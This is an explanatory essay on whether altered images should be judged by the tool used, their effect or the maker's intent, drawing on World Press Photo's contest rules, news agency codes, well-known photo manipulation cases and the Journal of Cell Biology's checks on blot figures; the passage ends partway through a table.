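# Judging Synthetic Media by the Intent Behind an Alteration Rather Than the Tool Used

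## Tool, effect and intent: three ways to judge an altered image

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that software, particularly AI, has generated or altered. An alteration is any change to a file after its capture or creation, whatever tool made it, from brightening a photograph to erasing a person from it. Newspapers, scientific journals, social media platforms and legislators have to decide which alterations to accept, label or punish. They can judge an alteration by the tool used, its effect or the intent behind it.

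A process-based standard depends on how somebody made or changed the content, such as whether they used AI. An effect-based standard depends on whether the content misleads its audience or changes what the evidence shows. An intent-based standard depends on what the maker or publisher meant to achieve. An AI-generated picture of a massacre that never happened, posted to start a riot, fails all three. The standards can give different results for less extreme pictures, which may pass or fail according to which standard a newsroom or platform has written into its rules.

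Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a file. Content Credentials, one scheme for keeping this record, attaches signed data to the file under a technical standard called C2PA. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, such as a faint pattern in the pixels, that software can detect as a sign of the content's origin. Generative fill uses AI to add or replace content in an area of an image that the user marks. Other AI editors work from a typed sentence. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these editors regenerate the whole image even when the user asks for one small change.

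A process label, such as "AI-generated", shows the audience how content was made, while a harm label warns them that the content may mislead, however it was made. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) built two survey experiments around that distinction in *Labeling AI-generated media online*.

### One photograph, six versions

Suppose six versions of a press photograph of a street protest, showing a crowd, some police and a few bystanders, reach the public. The table shows whether each standard would catch each version. The process-based standard has two columns because its narrow form covers only AI, while its broad form covers alteration by any tool.

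| Version | Process (AI only) | Process (any tool) | Effect | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI noise reduction over the whole frame | Yes | Only if the rule does not exempt routine adjustments | No, unless it smears or invents detail | No |
| Generative fill removes a dust spot | Yes | Only if the rule does not exempt routine clean-up | No | No |
| An editor removes a bystander by hand, without AI | No | Yes | Depends on whether the bystander mattered | Depends on the reason |
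| Generative fill removes a police officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the editor meant to hide the police |
| The picture is untouched but carries a false date and place | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the publisher knew |
| A fully AI-generated scene, openly published as an illustration | Yes | Yes | No, as long as the disclosure stays attached | No |

The narrow rule works poorly in these cases. It flags the dust spot, which tells a viewer nothing about the protest, but misses the bystander's removal because somebody used an older tool. It also treats the dust spot and the police officer alike, since a note that an editor used generative fill would read the same for both.

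Widening the rule to all tools removes the oddity about the bystander, but the rule then needs exemptions, or nearly every published photograph would break it. The coding guide in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, treats generative AI, Photoshop and computer graphics alike. It also lists standard adjustments, such as changing colour or contrast and levelling the horizon. The list includes colourising black-and-white pictures, which not everyone would call routine. Drawing up such a list means asking what each change does to the picture, so a rule meant to be about process also comes to depend on effect. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) also relies on effect. It proposes basing labelling on whether AI materially changes the "communicative status" of the content, and it counts beauty filters and background extension as borderline.

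Effect and intent can also differ. If an editor removes the bystander only to tidy the composition, and he later turns out to have witnessed an assault, the edit has a harmful effect despite its harmless intent. Another editor might erase one officer to make the protest look unpoliced but overlook three more in the background. That edit is meant to deceive, but it has almost no effect.

No process-based standard catches the false date and place, because nobody altered the file. A signed record of when and where the camera took the picture could expose the caption, but the fault would still be in the caption. Misleading captions on authentic pictures are common. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected posts on X that volunteers had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's fact-checking system, between January 2021 and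 January 2026. Of about 66,000 posts with images, 60.2% used authentic pictures in a misleading context, 23.3% used edited pictures and 16.3% used AI-generated ones. Among videos, the share of authentic but miscaptioned material was 75.6%. Software did most of the sorting, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 87% to 95% of a sample that they checked by hand.

An AI-only rule, perfectly enforced, would therefore have reached about one in six of the misleading images. The sample contains only posts that somebody had flagged, so it cannot show how much AI content is harmless. David Rand, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in an MIT Sloan article that much AI-generated content does not mislead and that much misleading content does not come from AI. Origin still had some bearing on harm on X, where AI-generated images appeared among the most popular 1% of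 flagged posts about one and a half times as often as expected from their overall share.

### The argument for intent

In *Not Real, but True*, a 2025 post on the blog Thoughts of a Bohemian, Paul Melcher, who advises companies on visual authenticity, argues that photojournalism should judge images by intent rather than by tool. He starts from the claim that every photograph is a selection, because the photographer picks the spot, the lens and the moment, and above all decides what to leave out. He therefore sees a news photograph as a kind of testimony rather than a scientific record. If he is right, no tool marks the border between recording and inventing, and a list of forbidden tools will always lag behind the technology. A sincere effort to convey what happened is what makes testimony good. Melcher therefore doesn't object to an editor removing an "ugly cable" from the corner of a frame.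 He even accepts AI-generated images of real events, which he likens to courtroom sketches and re-enactments, provided that the publisher presents them openly. He rules out "the intent to inform deceitfully".

Judged by intent, the noise reduction, the dust spot removal and the open illustration are acceptable, and so is removing the bystander if the editor only wanted a cleaner picture. Removing the officer and using the false caption are not.

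A photographer's intent is hard to know. Melcher says a jury needs to see the picture's provenance and a full list of what its maker did to it between capture and submission. Both are records of process, so he judges intent but infers it from the process. The method fails if the photographer hides the list.

His other writing shows how hard it is to keep effect-based and process-based tests apart. In an earlier Kaptur post, *Rethinking Photography in the Age of AI*, he wrote that in theory a label should depend on whether the depicted thing ever existed, which is an effect-based test. He then concluded that photography meant to represent reality must be "raw capture, or nothing", which is about as strict as a process-based rule can be.

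In January 2026, Kristi Noem, the US Homeland Security Secretary, posted a real arrest photograph of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong, who looked calm as an officer led her away. Thirty-three minutes later, the White House account posted the same picture with Armstrong's face altered so that she appeared to sob. A White House spokesman replied to criticism with "The memes will continue." In *When Governments Lie with Pixels*, also on Thoughts of a Bohemian, Melcher calls any undisclosed alteration of what the camera captured an attempt to deceive, whoever makes it. That amounts to presuming deceptive intent whenever someone changes a picture without disclosing it. The rule is workable, and it spares whoever is judging the image from deciding whether the spokesman's talk of memes was a sincere defence. But it would also condemn the quiet deletion of the cable, unless one adds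 that a cable carries no information worth having, which means judging the deletion by its effect rather than its intent.

Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, who work on the ethics of information technology at the University of Zurich, also arrive at intent, but by criticizing the visible "AI-generated" label. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (2026), they argue that a watermark encodes only that a certain model produced the material. When a platform turns that fact into a label, audiences mistake it for a verdict on reliability. People can fabricate lies without AI, and AI can produce accurate teaching material. Under the definition they use, disinformation depends on the intention to deceive, which cannot be determined from the material's origin.

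They add that the label misdescribes how people work. Suppose an artist generates a first sketch with AI and then paints over most of it by hand. If the watermark survives, a platform labels the whole work AI-generated, and if it doesn't, the work counts as entirely human. Both results are wrong, because a watermark is either detectable or not and can't show how much of the work was done by hand. They also point out that nobody stamps a photograph "camera-generated" or a manuscript with the name of the word processor.

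Their argument has some force in the protest example. An "AI-generated" label would go on the honest illustration but not on the picture with the false caption. A viewer who had learned to look for labels might even trust the miscaptioned picture more because it had none, which is the kind of misplaced confidence Germani and Spitale expect.

Their remedy is less convincing than their diagnosis. They want makers to add a short, readable disclosure of how they used AI and who checked the result. This gives more information than a one-word label, but it still describes the process, and it relies on the person with the most reason to leave things out. An editor who has erased a police officer from an image, for example, will not disclose it.

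### The argument for process

Melcher's analogy with testimony leaves out a difference between photographs and witnesses. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, argues, following the philosopher Kendall Walton, that a camera records what is in front of it regardless of the photographer's beliefs, whereas a painter can include only what the painter noticed or believed. If the officer had stood elsewhere, the picture would have been different, whatever the photographer thought was going on. A viewer can therefore learn things from a photograph that the photographer never knew.

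The well-meant removal of the bystander looks worse in this light. The editor believes the man is unimportant, and that part of the picture now depicts this belief. Melcher could reply that the framing had already cut out half the street, but viewers can see where a frame ends, while they can't see that a stretch of pavement is invented. So there is reason to care how someone made an image even when nobody meant harm, at least when people want to use it as evidence.

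Magnus does not think this draws a simple line between cameras and AI. A system that has learned from photographs of Abraham Lincoln will produce something like Lincoln's face whatever the user believes about Lincoln, which is also a kind of mechanical link. He finds the difference in the mistakes each can make. When he misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the software drew someone who looked little like Lincoln, and a camera cannot go wrong in that way. The difference is clearer for the generated protest, because the picture may accurately show what protests tend to look like, but nothing in it depends on what happened in that street on that day.

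Deepfakes are realistic videos made with machine learning that often show people doing things they never did. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues that they reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers, which harms genuine recordings too. Habgood-Coote is less worried in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), because social norms support our trust in recordings and people have long manipulated photographs. If that trust depends mostly on social norms, we need to protect an expectation of honesty, which we can do without banning any tool.

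The more practical argument for process is that software can record it. Editing software can log each use of generative fill as it happens, for every file, without anyone having to establish why it was used. No comparable record exists for intent. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the moderation of hate speech and other online abuse in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, note that intent "is not a feature of content itself". It belongs to people, and several may be involved with one image. The photographer of the protest may have been honest, the person who attached the false date may have been malicious, and a third person who shared the post may have believed it. An intent-based standard has to specify whose intent counts, and whether it requires purpose, a conscious wish for the result, or only knowledge that the result was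 likely, a distinction that courts already use.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model could infer the purpose of an edit from the edited image alone, choosing among seven classes such as commercial, privacy, humour and misinformation. They define purpose as the plausible uses of the edit, "not its author's motive", which makes the task easier than finding real intent. The model was right 64.2% of the time on kinds of edit included in its training, compared with 58.6% for always choosing the most common class. On new kinds of edit, it did no better than that baseline. Two human reviewers agreed about the main purpose in 79% of cases, which suggests that people can do this fairly well, but not well enough to convict someone on the image alone.

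Judging an image by its effect falls somewhere between judging it by tool and judging it by intent. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes an image without a caption, searches the web and decides whether the facts support the situation shown, regardless of how the picture was made. On 1,527 test images, the trained version reached 79% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and refuted images. The best model tested in the same system reached almost 82%. Roughly one error in five is a lot for a platform that handles millions of pictures. Factual support is also only part of effect, which depends on the audience as well. For example, a cartoonish picture of a president riding a dinosaur is false but misleads nobody.

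Judging an image by the process used to alter it keeps its advantage only when someone records that process at the time, because working it out afterwards is less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues trained detectors on the output of one AI editor. On a scale where 50 is chance, the detectors scored 93 to 100 on that editor's images but 41 to 70 on another editor's versions of the same photographs. They had largely learned to recognise the tool, and they flagged its output even when the edit had been undone.

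A record of how an image was made also suits a bright-line rule, which people can apply without weighing effect or intent in each case. If a photo contest bans generative fill outright, entrants know what is allowed and judges don't have to work out anyone's motives. The drawback is that the ban also disqualifies an entrant who used the tool only to remove a dust spot. Germani and Spitale concede much of this argument. They accept that watermarks help platforms manage automated content in bulk, and they say their own preferred disclosures "cannot scale to billions of objects".

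### Labelling and evasion

The choice of standard affects when AI content should get a label and what the label should tell people, and its wording affects how they respond. Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz, in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, describe the choice as one between intent to deceive and the potential to deceive regardless of intent. They also ask how much AI involvement should trigger a label, now that AI has some part in nearly everything people see online.

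Their worry that people could remove or fake such labels leads to the other question, how to judge detection evasion. Detection evasion means removing, hiding or forging the signs by which people or software recognise altered or AI-made content. A picture editor who shrinks the openly published illustration to fit a web page may damage its watermark without knowing it had one. A propagandist may run the picture with the missing officer through a tool built to strip the mark. Someone else may stamp an AI watermark on the genuine photograph so that a real protest looks staged. The first two people have degraded a watermark, and the third has used no AI to change the scene. Anyone writing a rule against evasion has to decide whether tampering is enough to break it, or whether it matters what the tampering led people to believe and what the person was trying to do.

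## World Press Photo's rules for news photographs

World Press Photo, a foundation in Amsterdam, runs an annual contest for news and documentary photographers. The 2026 contest drew 57,376 pictures from 3,747 photographers in 141 countries, according to World Press Photo's *2026 Contest winners announced* (2026). The contest has no authority over what newspapers print, but photo agencies often align their own standards with its rules, as The Conversation noted in an article about a retouched photograph of the Princess of Wales. The foundation publishes its review procedure and, in some years, the number of entries it threw out, so outsiders can see how it applies the rules.

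The rules forbid manipulation, but that word covers several kinds of conduct, and the foundation does not judge them all in the same way.

| What the photographer did | What the decision depends on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staged or re-created an event | Intent to mislead, and disclosure in the caption | Fact-checkers examine the winners |
| Added, removed, rearranged, reversed or distorted a person or object | A bright line | Analysts find the change and the organisers exclude the entry |
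| Changed colour or contrast | Effect: whether the change is significant | The global jury |
| Used generative fill or an AI enlarger | The tool | Nobody needs to weigh anything, because the tool breaks the rules |
| Used AI noise reduction or automatic adjustments | Effect: whether the tool added or removed information | The organisers and the global jury |
| Used a phone's HDR, portrait, creative lighting or panorama mode | The tool | Nobody needs to weigh anything, because the picture is ineligible |

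### Staging, retouching and toning

Intent matters most for staging. Under the code of ethics in World Press Photo's *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest*, entrants "must not intend to mislead by recreating or staging events". World Press Photo's public guide to the rules, *What counts as manipulation*, defines staging as arranging something "in order to mislead the audience". Photographers may re-enact events for a clear purpose if they are open about it, and they must disclose in the caption any direct influence they had over the scene. If a photographer arrives after a woman has stopped bailing out her flooded kitchen and asks her to start again, whether he has broken the code depends on his reason and his caption. Photographers may also pose people for portraits, but not doing things those people wouldn't ordinarily do.

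The caption requirement makes the intent clause enforceable. Fact-checkers can't observe the photographer's intent, but they can try to find out whether he directed the woman and check whether the caption says so. If he directed her and didn't disclose it, he will struggle to claim an honest purpose. Melcher draws the same inference from undisclosed alterations.

World Press Photo does not consider intent when it judges changes made to a photograph after it was taken. Entry rule 17 excludes photographs altered by "adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people and/or objects" within the frame. The foundation makes two exceptions, for cropping out extraneous details and for removing sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives. Forbidden removals include shadows, reflected spots of light, small objects and marks on a person's body, whether or not they mattered. Forbidden additions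 include painting in details and copying material along the border to make a neat crop possible.

A photographer may crop out a bystander at the edge of the frame but may not clone him out. The distinction can look arbitrary because viewers lose sight of him either way, but a crop, like the original framing, adds nothing invented to the picture. Dust gets an exception for a related reason, because it was on the sensor and not in the street. Retouching it does invent a few pixels, so whoever wrote the exception had already judged that the effect would be negligible. The bright-line rule therefore includes some judgments about effect, made in advance for everybody.

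Photographers may adjust colour and contrast, unless the new hues diverge significantly from the originals or the changes obscure or eliminate information. The global jury decides afterwards which changes are significant, with a video of past problems as a guide. Darkening a background until three police officers vanish removes them as surely as cloning them out. But photographers darken parts of pictures all the time, and toning becomes erasure only gradually, so it would be hard to draw a clear line between the two.

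The rules allow photographers to convert a picture to black and white, even though this discards all its colour, so the jury isn't judging how much has changed. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016) describes a series by Francesco Zizola that won second prize in its section in black and white and third place in another competition in colour. Viewers know that the sea isn't grey, so the conversion doesn't mislead them, but nothing warns them when somebody turns a pale sky stormy.

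### Which tools the contest bans

World Press Photo automatically disqualifies generated images and any entry that uses generative fill. It also bans AI enlargers such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI because they rely on generative models that introduce new information. It allows limited use of other AI tools, including noise reduction, automatic adjustments to levels and colours, and object selection, provided they do not significantly change the image as a whole, add information or remove information that the camera captured.

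The contest therefore separates noise reduction from generative fill. Alvin Greis complains in Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) that many AI bans fail to do this. But the separation depends partly on how strongly the photographer applies the tool. According to World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024), the global jury excluded two entries that year for heavy use of Adobe's Denoise, because it adds new information at full strength. The same objection applies to enlargers, but an enlarger has to invent pixels whenever it runs, which is a reason to ban it outright, while mild noise reduction may invent almost nothing.

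The ban on generative fill has no such gradations. Photographers may not use the tool even to remove a speck of sensor dust, though they may remove it with an ordinary retouching brush.

The phone rule is harder to justify. HDR mode combines several exposures, which conflicts with the contest's requirement of a single frame and a single exposure, and portrait mode blurs the background with software. The photographer Glyn Dewis doubts that the limits on HDR, portrait mode and stitched panoramas have much to do with AI. He thinks they show that "unmanipulated photograph" stopped being a simple category long before generative AI. The contest allows a phone's standard mode, but many recent phones combine exposures in that mode too, so a photo that follows the rule may still blend several moments.

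### How the review works

Most entries never reach the manipulation review. Staff check every entry for visible breaches, such as stitched images or added borders. Six regional juries then narrow the entries over three rounds, and the global jury reduces them to eight or nine per category in each region. With three categories and six regions, that leaves about 150 entries before the finals.

Entrants who reached the later stages of the 2026 contest had to provide the file as the camera recorded it between 26 January and 22 February, according to World Press Photo's *Verification process*. Entrants who fail to supply the files are eliminated. A single RAW file, which holds the unprocessed data from the sensor, was enough. Photographers who had shot JPEGs, which are easier to rework, had to send at least seven frames: the entry, three taken before it and three taken after it. Phone photographers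 had to email a similar series directly from the phone, and film photographers had to send unedited scans and a contact sheet. The neighbouring frames make cheating harder, because anyone who retouched the supposed original would have to retouch the others to match. A camera that signs each file when it takes the picture, as some do for Content Credentials, could offer a similar assurance from a single frame.

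World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes how two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. They load both images into Photoshop as separate layers, align them and switch back and forth, so that anything added or removed appears and disappears. They use Photoshop's blending modes to bring out smaller differences. They also compare histograms, which chart how many pixels fall at each level of brightness, to see whether darkening or lightening has destroyed information, and examine the pictures at full size, with one image pixel to each screen pixel.

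If the analysts have technical questions, they email the entrant, who has 24 hours to respond. This exchange does not examine the entrant's motives. If the analysts find that somebody has added, removed, rearranged, reversed or distorted people or objects, the organisers exclude the entry and can exclude the photographer's other entries. The global jury decides whether entries with heavy toning stay in the contest. If the jury rejects one picture from a story, unaltered pictures taken in the contest year can move to the category for single photographs. Photographers learn the decision only after the foundation has announced the winners.

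In 2024 the analysts reviewed 141 entries. The organisers excluded nine for cloning, which means covering part of a picture with material copied from elsewhere in it, and the jury excluded 29 for toning. More than a quarter of the reviewed entries failed, about three-quarters of them under the effect-based test for toning. Processing accounted for a similar share of exclusions in 2016, when TIME reported seven for cloning and 22 for extreme processing among 174 finalists. Photographers seem to understand the rule about objects better than the one about toning, where they have to guess what a jury will consider significant. But they may also be more tempted to overdo the contrast than to erase somebody.

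Staging comes up later still, once the jury has chosen winners. Outside researchers then check whether the people named are in the picture, whether the event happened, and whether the place and date are right. This step can catch a false caption on an unaltered file, but it covers only the winners. After the awards, anyone with evidence can bring an allegation to the foundation's executive director. A panel of the director, two jury chairs and a specialist lawyer must decide unanimously whether to disqualify the winner. If they can't agree, the director decides.

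### The reversal on AI images

In November 2023, World Press Photo briefly planned to allow generative AI in its contest's Open Format category, which already included work that mixed photographs with drawings and text. On a page it has since archived, World Press Photo reasoned that a photograph records light at a physical moment, so generative AI cannot make one. But it saw no logic in restricting the tools used to make the non-photographic parts of an Open Format entry. Photographs had to remain central to the work, entirely generated entries would still be ineligible, and entrants had to specify whether and how much they had used generative AI.

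This was a disclosure rule much like the one Melcher favours, and photographers objected within days. On 20 November the foundation gave in to the objections and extended the ban on generative fill and fully generated images to Open Format, citing its "long-standing values of accuracy and trustworthiness" (World Press Photo, *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*, 2023). PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023) described the change two days later.

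The foundation was more plausibly concerned about the contest's reputation, since people who heard that AI images could win might doubt the other winners. It didn't argue that a disclosed AI drawing beside a photograph would mislead anyone. DIYPhotography's *World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI-generated imagery* pointed out that AI-generated images had never been eligible for the main award, World Press Photo of the Year, but a headline about AI in the contest would not have made that clear. In the 2024 contest, the organisers flagged three Open Format entries as possibly containing generative AI, and the analysts found none in any of them.

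The 2026 contest had no Open Format category. In its *Frequently asked questions*, World Press Photo answers "No" to whether an artificially generated image could win the 2027 contest, which opened on 1 December 2026.

### The press codes

The National Press Photographers Association, a US professional body for photojournalists, and the Associated Press (AP), the news agency, put different standards first. The association has long told members not to manipulate images in ways that can "mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". That standard depends on the effect of the change, so a photographer who cloned out a stray cable could argue that it misled nobody. For events in front of the camera, the association's standard is based on intent, and photographers are told not to intentionally alter or influence what they are covering.

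The AP's rules are less open to interpretation. Its standards have long included the sentence "No element should be digitally added to or subtracted from any photograph", with an exception for dust and scratches. For toning, it uses an effect-based test much like World Press Photo's and rejects changes that substantially alter the original scene. The AP has prohibited even red-eye removal. The Conversation reports that Getty Images, a picture agency, allows it, along with minor colour changes and dust removal.

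The French agency AFP, as quoted in The Conversation, forbids staging or editing a picture "to give a misleading or false picture of events", which could refer to the photographer's intent or the picture's effect. The AP's AI policy, quoted in the same article, is clearer. It bars the agency from transmitting generated images that are "suspected or proven to be false depictions of reality", though the AP may use a generated illustration that is itself the subject of a news story if the caption labels it. That part of the policy depends on effect, while the older sentence about adding and subtracting elements already covers generative fill in news photographs.

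### Three altered photographs

Brian Walski was covering the invasion of Iraq for the Los Angeles Times in 2003. On 31 March the paper published his picture of a British soldier near Basra gesturing at a crowd of civilians, including a man carrying a child. An employee of the Hartford Courant, which also used the picture, noticed that some people in the background appeared twice. Walski admitted that he had combined two frames taken moments apart to improve the composition. The Los Angeles Times fired him and told its readers why.

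Both frames were genuine, but the composite shows a moment between the soldier and the man that neither frame recorded. It therefore fails an effect-based standard as well as the bright line, even if Walski only wanted a stronger picture. Scientific American reports that another photographer, Liu Weiqing of China, resigned along with his editor after people found flaws in his composite of antelope and a train, including a line where two images met.

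Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer, was part of the Associated Press (AP) team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2013 for its pictures of the Syrian war. In September 2013 he photographed a rebel fighter taking cover, and he later used software to remove another journalist's video camera from the lower left corner. After he told his editors, the AP reviewed the nearly 500 pictures he had filed and found no other alteration. In January 2014 the agency ended its relationship with him and removed his work from its public archive. Its director of photography, Santiago Lyon, acknowledged that the corner had little news importance.

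Contreras could have reasonably defended the edit under the association's code, since the fighter, the weapon and the landscape were all as he had seen them. But the camera he removed showed that at least one other journalist was close to the fighter, and a viewer who saw it might have wondered whether the fighter was acting for the press. The first clause of World Press Photo's code requires photographers to be aware of how their presence can influence a scene. A photographer who removes a colleague from a picture removes one sign of that influence, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

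The Princess of Wales's picture came from outside the profession. On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a portrait of her with her three children, the first official photograph of her since abdominal surgery in January. Within hours, the AP, AFP, Reuters and Getty Images issued kill orders, telling clients to stop using it. The AP pointed to a misalignment around Princess Charlotte's left hand. The next day the princess apologised and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing.

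A family portrait is a gentler kind of picture than a war scene, and the agencies had no evidence of an attempt to deceive. But the palace had released it while people were speculating about the princess's health, so readers were examining it as evidence that she was well. According to The Conversation, the withdrawal meant only that the picture failed the agencies' editing standards, not that it was AI-generated or fake, but many people took it to mean more. A kill order for a breach of editing rules can sound like an accusation of lying, as can an "AI-generated" label.

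### Why a trivial removal can cost a photographer a job

The rules are usually explained as a way to protect trust. World Press Photo says in *Why manipulation matters* that it wants audiences to trust the accuracy and fairness of the winning photographs. People have long worried that audiences would lose this trust. *Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), a report on manipulation and news photography, quotes the photographer Philip Jones Griffiths predicting in 1999 that his generation would probably be the last to accept the integrity of the photograph.

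The stronger reason to object to a harmless edit is that it casts doubt on the photographer's unaltered pictures. Trust alone doesn't explain the objection, since viewers who never learn of the edit lose nothing they would notice. But an agency sells photographs to editors who weren't there and can't check them, and it often employs photographers whom no editor can supervise. Once it knows that a photographer removes things he considers unimportant, it has to wonder what else he has removed. After Contreras altered one corner of one frame, the AP had to go through hundreds of his pictures.

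Photographers are also badly placed to judge which changes are trivial, because they want the better picture and often have little time. Walski and Contreras both mentioned the stress they had been working under. A tired photographer can excuse himself much more easily under a rule that requires weighing the effect of each change than under one that forbids altering any object.

The contest's history offers some evidence that photographers misjudge this. The foundation introduced its first rule on manipulation in 2009 and began requiring original files in 2014. In 2015 the jury rejected 20 entries at the penultimate stage, or 22%, according to Amateur Photographer. iMediaEthics reported that the figure was 8% the year before. Lars Boering, then the foundation's managing director, told TIME that some photographers couldn't resist removing small details to "clean up" an image. The foundation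 believed none of the photographers had tried to deceive anyone, so an intent-based standard would presumably have allowed all the rejected images. At the time, the contest allowed retouching that met "currently accepted standards in the industry", with the jury as the final judge. After an international consultation, the foundation revised its rules for 2016, and the share of finalists it disqualified fell to 16%. The drop was small, and the previous year's bad publicity may have contributed as much as the new wording.

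Violations of a bright-line rule are also easier to prove. Two analysts with the original file can establish that an object was removed, but to establish why, they would have to decide whether to believe the photographer. Some entrants disqualified in 2016 told the foundation that they had mistakenly sent a version meant for a gallery. That may well have been true, and Boering had some sympathy with the practice of keeping several versions. But a jury that accepted the excuse once would find it hard to refuse the next person. Biomedical journals have similar reasons for drawing firm lines around research figures.

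The first objection is that the penalties were disproportionate. Walski invented a scene and Contreras only tidied a corner, yet both lost their positions. A rule can be clear about what breaks it without carrying the same penalty for every breach, though defenders of strict rules sometimes treat equal penalties as necessary for clarity. The AP could have withdrawn the picture, published a correction and suspended Contreras, and the rule would have been just as clear. A harsher penalty might deter more people, but the AP learned of this edit because Contreras admitted it, and his punishment gives other photographers good reason to hide similar edits.

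Strict rules about pixels can also draw attention away from false captions on authentic pictures, the most common fault among the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues studied. World Press Photo partly addresses this by requiring accurate captions and checking them, but a newsroom that enforced only the retouching rule would miss most of the problem.

Sometimes altering a photograph is the responsible thing to do. World Press Photo requires photographers to obscure the identity of any child they identify as a victim of sexual abuse, but blurring the child's face on a computer afterwards would be hard to reconcile with its rule against distorting people within the frame. Under the code, photographers should instead protect identities while taking the picture or in the caption, which means turning the child away from the camera or using shadow, and leaving out the name. This works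 when the photographer knows about the abuse before taking the picture. If he learns of it later, the safest course for the child is an edit that the contest would probably reject, so he may have to keep the picture out of the competition.

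## The Journal of Cell Biology's checks on research figures

In cell biology a picture is often the result itself. For example, the evidence that a drug stops cells from making a certain protein may be a grey image with a few dark stripes. In 2002 the Journal of Cell Biology, published by Rockefeller University Press, began checking the figures in accepted papers for signs of editing, and many other journals have since copied its rules. Like World Press Photo, the journal has clear rules about which edits are allowed, but the consequences of breaking them are different. An author who breaks a rule usually has to redo the figure, and the journal revokes its acceptance of the paper only if the edit changed the finding.

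### What a blot shows and how an edit can change it

Mike Rossner, who set up the checks as the journal's managing editor, says in The Biologist's *Focus on* article about image manipulation (2018) that blots are the pictures authors manipulate most often. The usual kind is the Western blot, which shows whether a sample contains a particular protein and roughly how much. *Western blots* (2020), a post on the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik's blog Science Integrity Digest, explains how the technique is done.

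A researcher breaks up some cells and mixes their proteins with a detergent that unfolds them and gives them a negative charge. She puts each sample into its own slot along the top of a thin slab of gel and runs an electric current through it, which pulls the proteins towards the positive pole at the bottom. Each sample stays in its own column, called a lane. Short proteins move through the gel faster than long ones, so the proteins in each lane end up sorted by size. She then transfers them to a paper-like membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein she is studying. A second antibody, carrying a radioactive or light-emitting tag, attaches to the first and leaves a dark horizontal stripe, or band, on film or in a scan. The band's position shows the protein's size, and its thickness and darkness show how much of the protein the sample contained.

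Suppose she wants to know whether a drug stops cells from making the protein. The lane for untreated cells has a thick band and the lane for treated cells has a faint one, so the drug reduces the protein without eliminating it. If she erases the faint band in Photoshop, the figure falsely shows that the drug stops cells from making the protein entirely.

She could also mislead readers without altering either band. Laboratories often probe the same membrane for another protein, such as beta-actin, whose level in cells should stay steady whatever the experiment. This loading control shows whether the researcher loaded equal amounts of each sample. If the beta-actin band for the treated cells is faint too, she loaded less of that sample, and the drug may have done nothing. Pasting in a row of even beta-actin bands from another experiment would hide the mistake.

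Real bands vary in shape. They can look like pancakes, dumbbells or bow ties, and the background has its own spots, scratches and air bubbles. Two bands that match exactly are therefore suspicious, and so is a sudden break in the background.

### The journal's rules

Rossner led the writing of the Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct*, which sets out four guidelines that his press developed in 2002:

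- Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature within an image.
- They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance only across the whole image, and only if this does not obscure, eliminate or misrepresent anything in the original.
- If they group images from different gels, microscope fields or exposures, or from different parts of one gel, they must make the grouping visible, for example with dividing lines, and explain it in the legend.
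- If they can't produce the original data on request, the journal may revoke its acceptance of the paper.

Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies* also require authors to disclose non-linear adjustments, which can change some tones more than others.

The rule about features applies whatever the author believes. Deleting a stray band misrepresents the data even if she is sure the band is irrelevant. Adding a band also misrepresents the data, even if she accidentally loaded the wrong sample and knows the right one contains the protein. This reasoning is close to Magnus's point that a photograph can record things the photographer never noticed. Another biologist might recognise the stray band as a real and important protein, but only if it is still in the picture.

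This makes the journal stricter than World Press Photo about dirt. The contest lets photographers remove sensor dust, but the journal forbids authors to remove a blemish from a blot. Editors did not all agree about this at first. In a mid-2000s report reprinted in INOE Publishing House's *Integrity and Faking Science*, Emilie Marcus, then the editor of Cell, described a debate over whether authors could clone out a piece of dirt or fill in a tear. The stricter rule makes sense for blots because a smudge on a membrane can look much like a faint band, whereas a photographer can usually tell a speck on the sensor from an object in the street.

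The journal is more lenient about joins. An author may cut a whole lane out of a gel and close the gap if she leaves a thin line where the pieces meet. A news photographer who cut a strip out of the middle of a crowd would break the contest's rules even if he marked the join with a line. Readers of a research figure don't expect a view of a single moment, so a visible join gives them all the information they need.

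The contrast rule, like the contest's rule on toning, depends on the effect of the adjustment. Scanned blots always have some grey in the background. An author can remove it by raising the contrast evenly across the whole image, but faint bands may disappear too. Linda Miller, then US executive editor of Nature, argued against such tidying in 2008. "We like dirt—not all gels run perfectly," she said, adding that solid data don't need beautifying.

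### What happens when staff find an edit

The checks began after Rossner, while converting an author's figure to another file format, noticed by accident that somebody had tampered with it. The journal rejected the paper, and another journal soon published it, according to INOE Publishing House.

Staff now check the figures after a paper has passed peer review. They open the files in Photoshop and push the brightness and contrast to extremes, which reveals differences in the background grain where somebody has pasted in a band or joined two images. Young (2008) reported in *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research* that the check added about half an hour to each paper.

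| What staff find | What the editors ask for | What happens to the paper |
|---|---|---|
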